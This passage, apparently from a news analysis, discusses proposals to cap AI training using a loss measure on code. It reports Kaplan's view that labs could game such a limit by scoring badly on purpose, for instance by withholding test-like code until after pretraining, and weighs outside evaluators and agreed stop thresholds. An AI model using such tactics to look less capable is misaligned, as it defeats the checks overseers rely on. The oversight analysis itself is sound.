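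Kaplan also thought the measure would be easy to game. Under a limit, companies would want to score badly, which is easier than cheating to score well. A lab could leave the kind of code used in the test out of pretraining and teach it to the model later. Each lab also measures its loss on its own private code, so nobody can compare OpenAI's 0.76 with a figure from Anthropic, and rivals would have to trust a lab about both its score and what the score meant.

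An outside body could give every lab the same secret text and measure the results itself. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan wants evaluators to work inside the labs. Those evaluators could run such a test and check what a lab had done after pretraining. Rivals would then see the same signal, but they would also need to agree beforehand on the score at which everyone stops and on who decides when they may start again. By early December OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a curve but had not agreed on a common test or limit.
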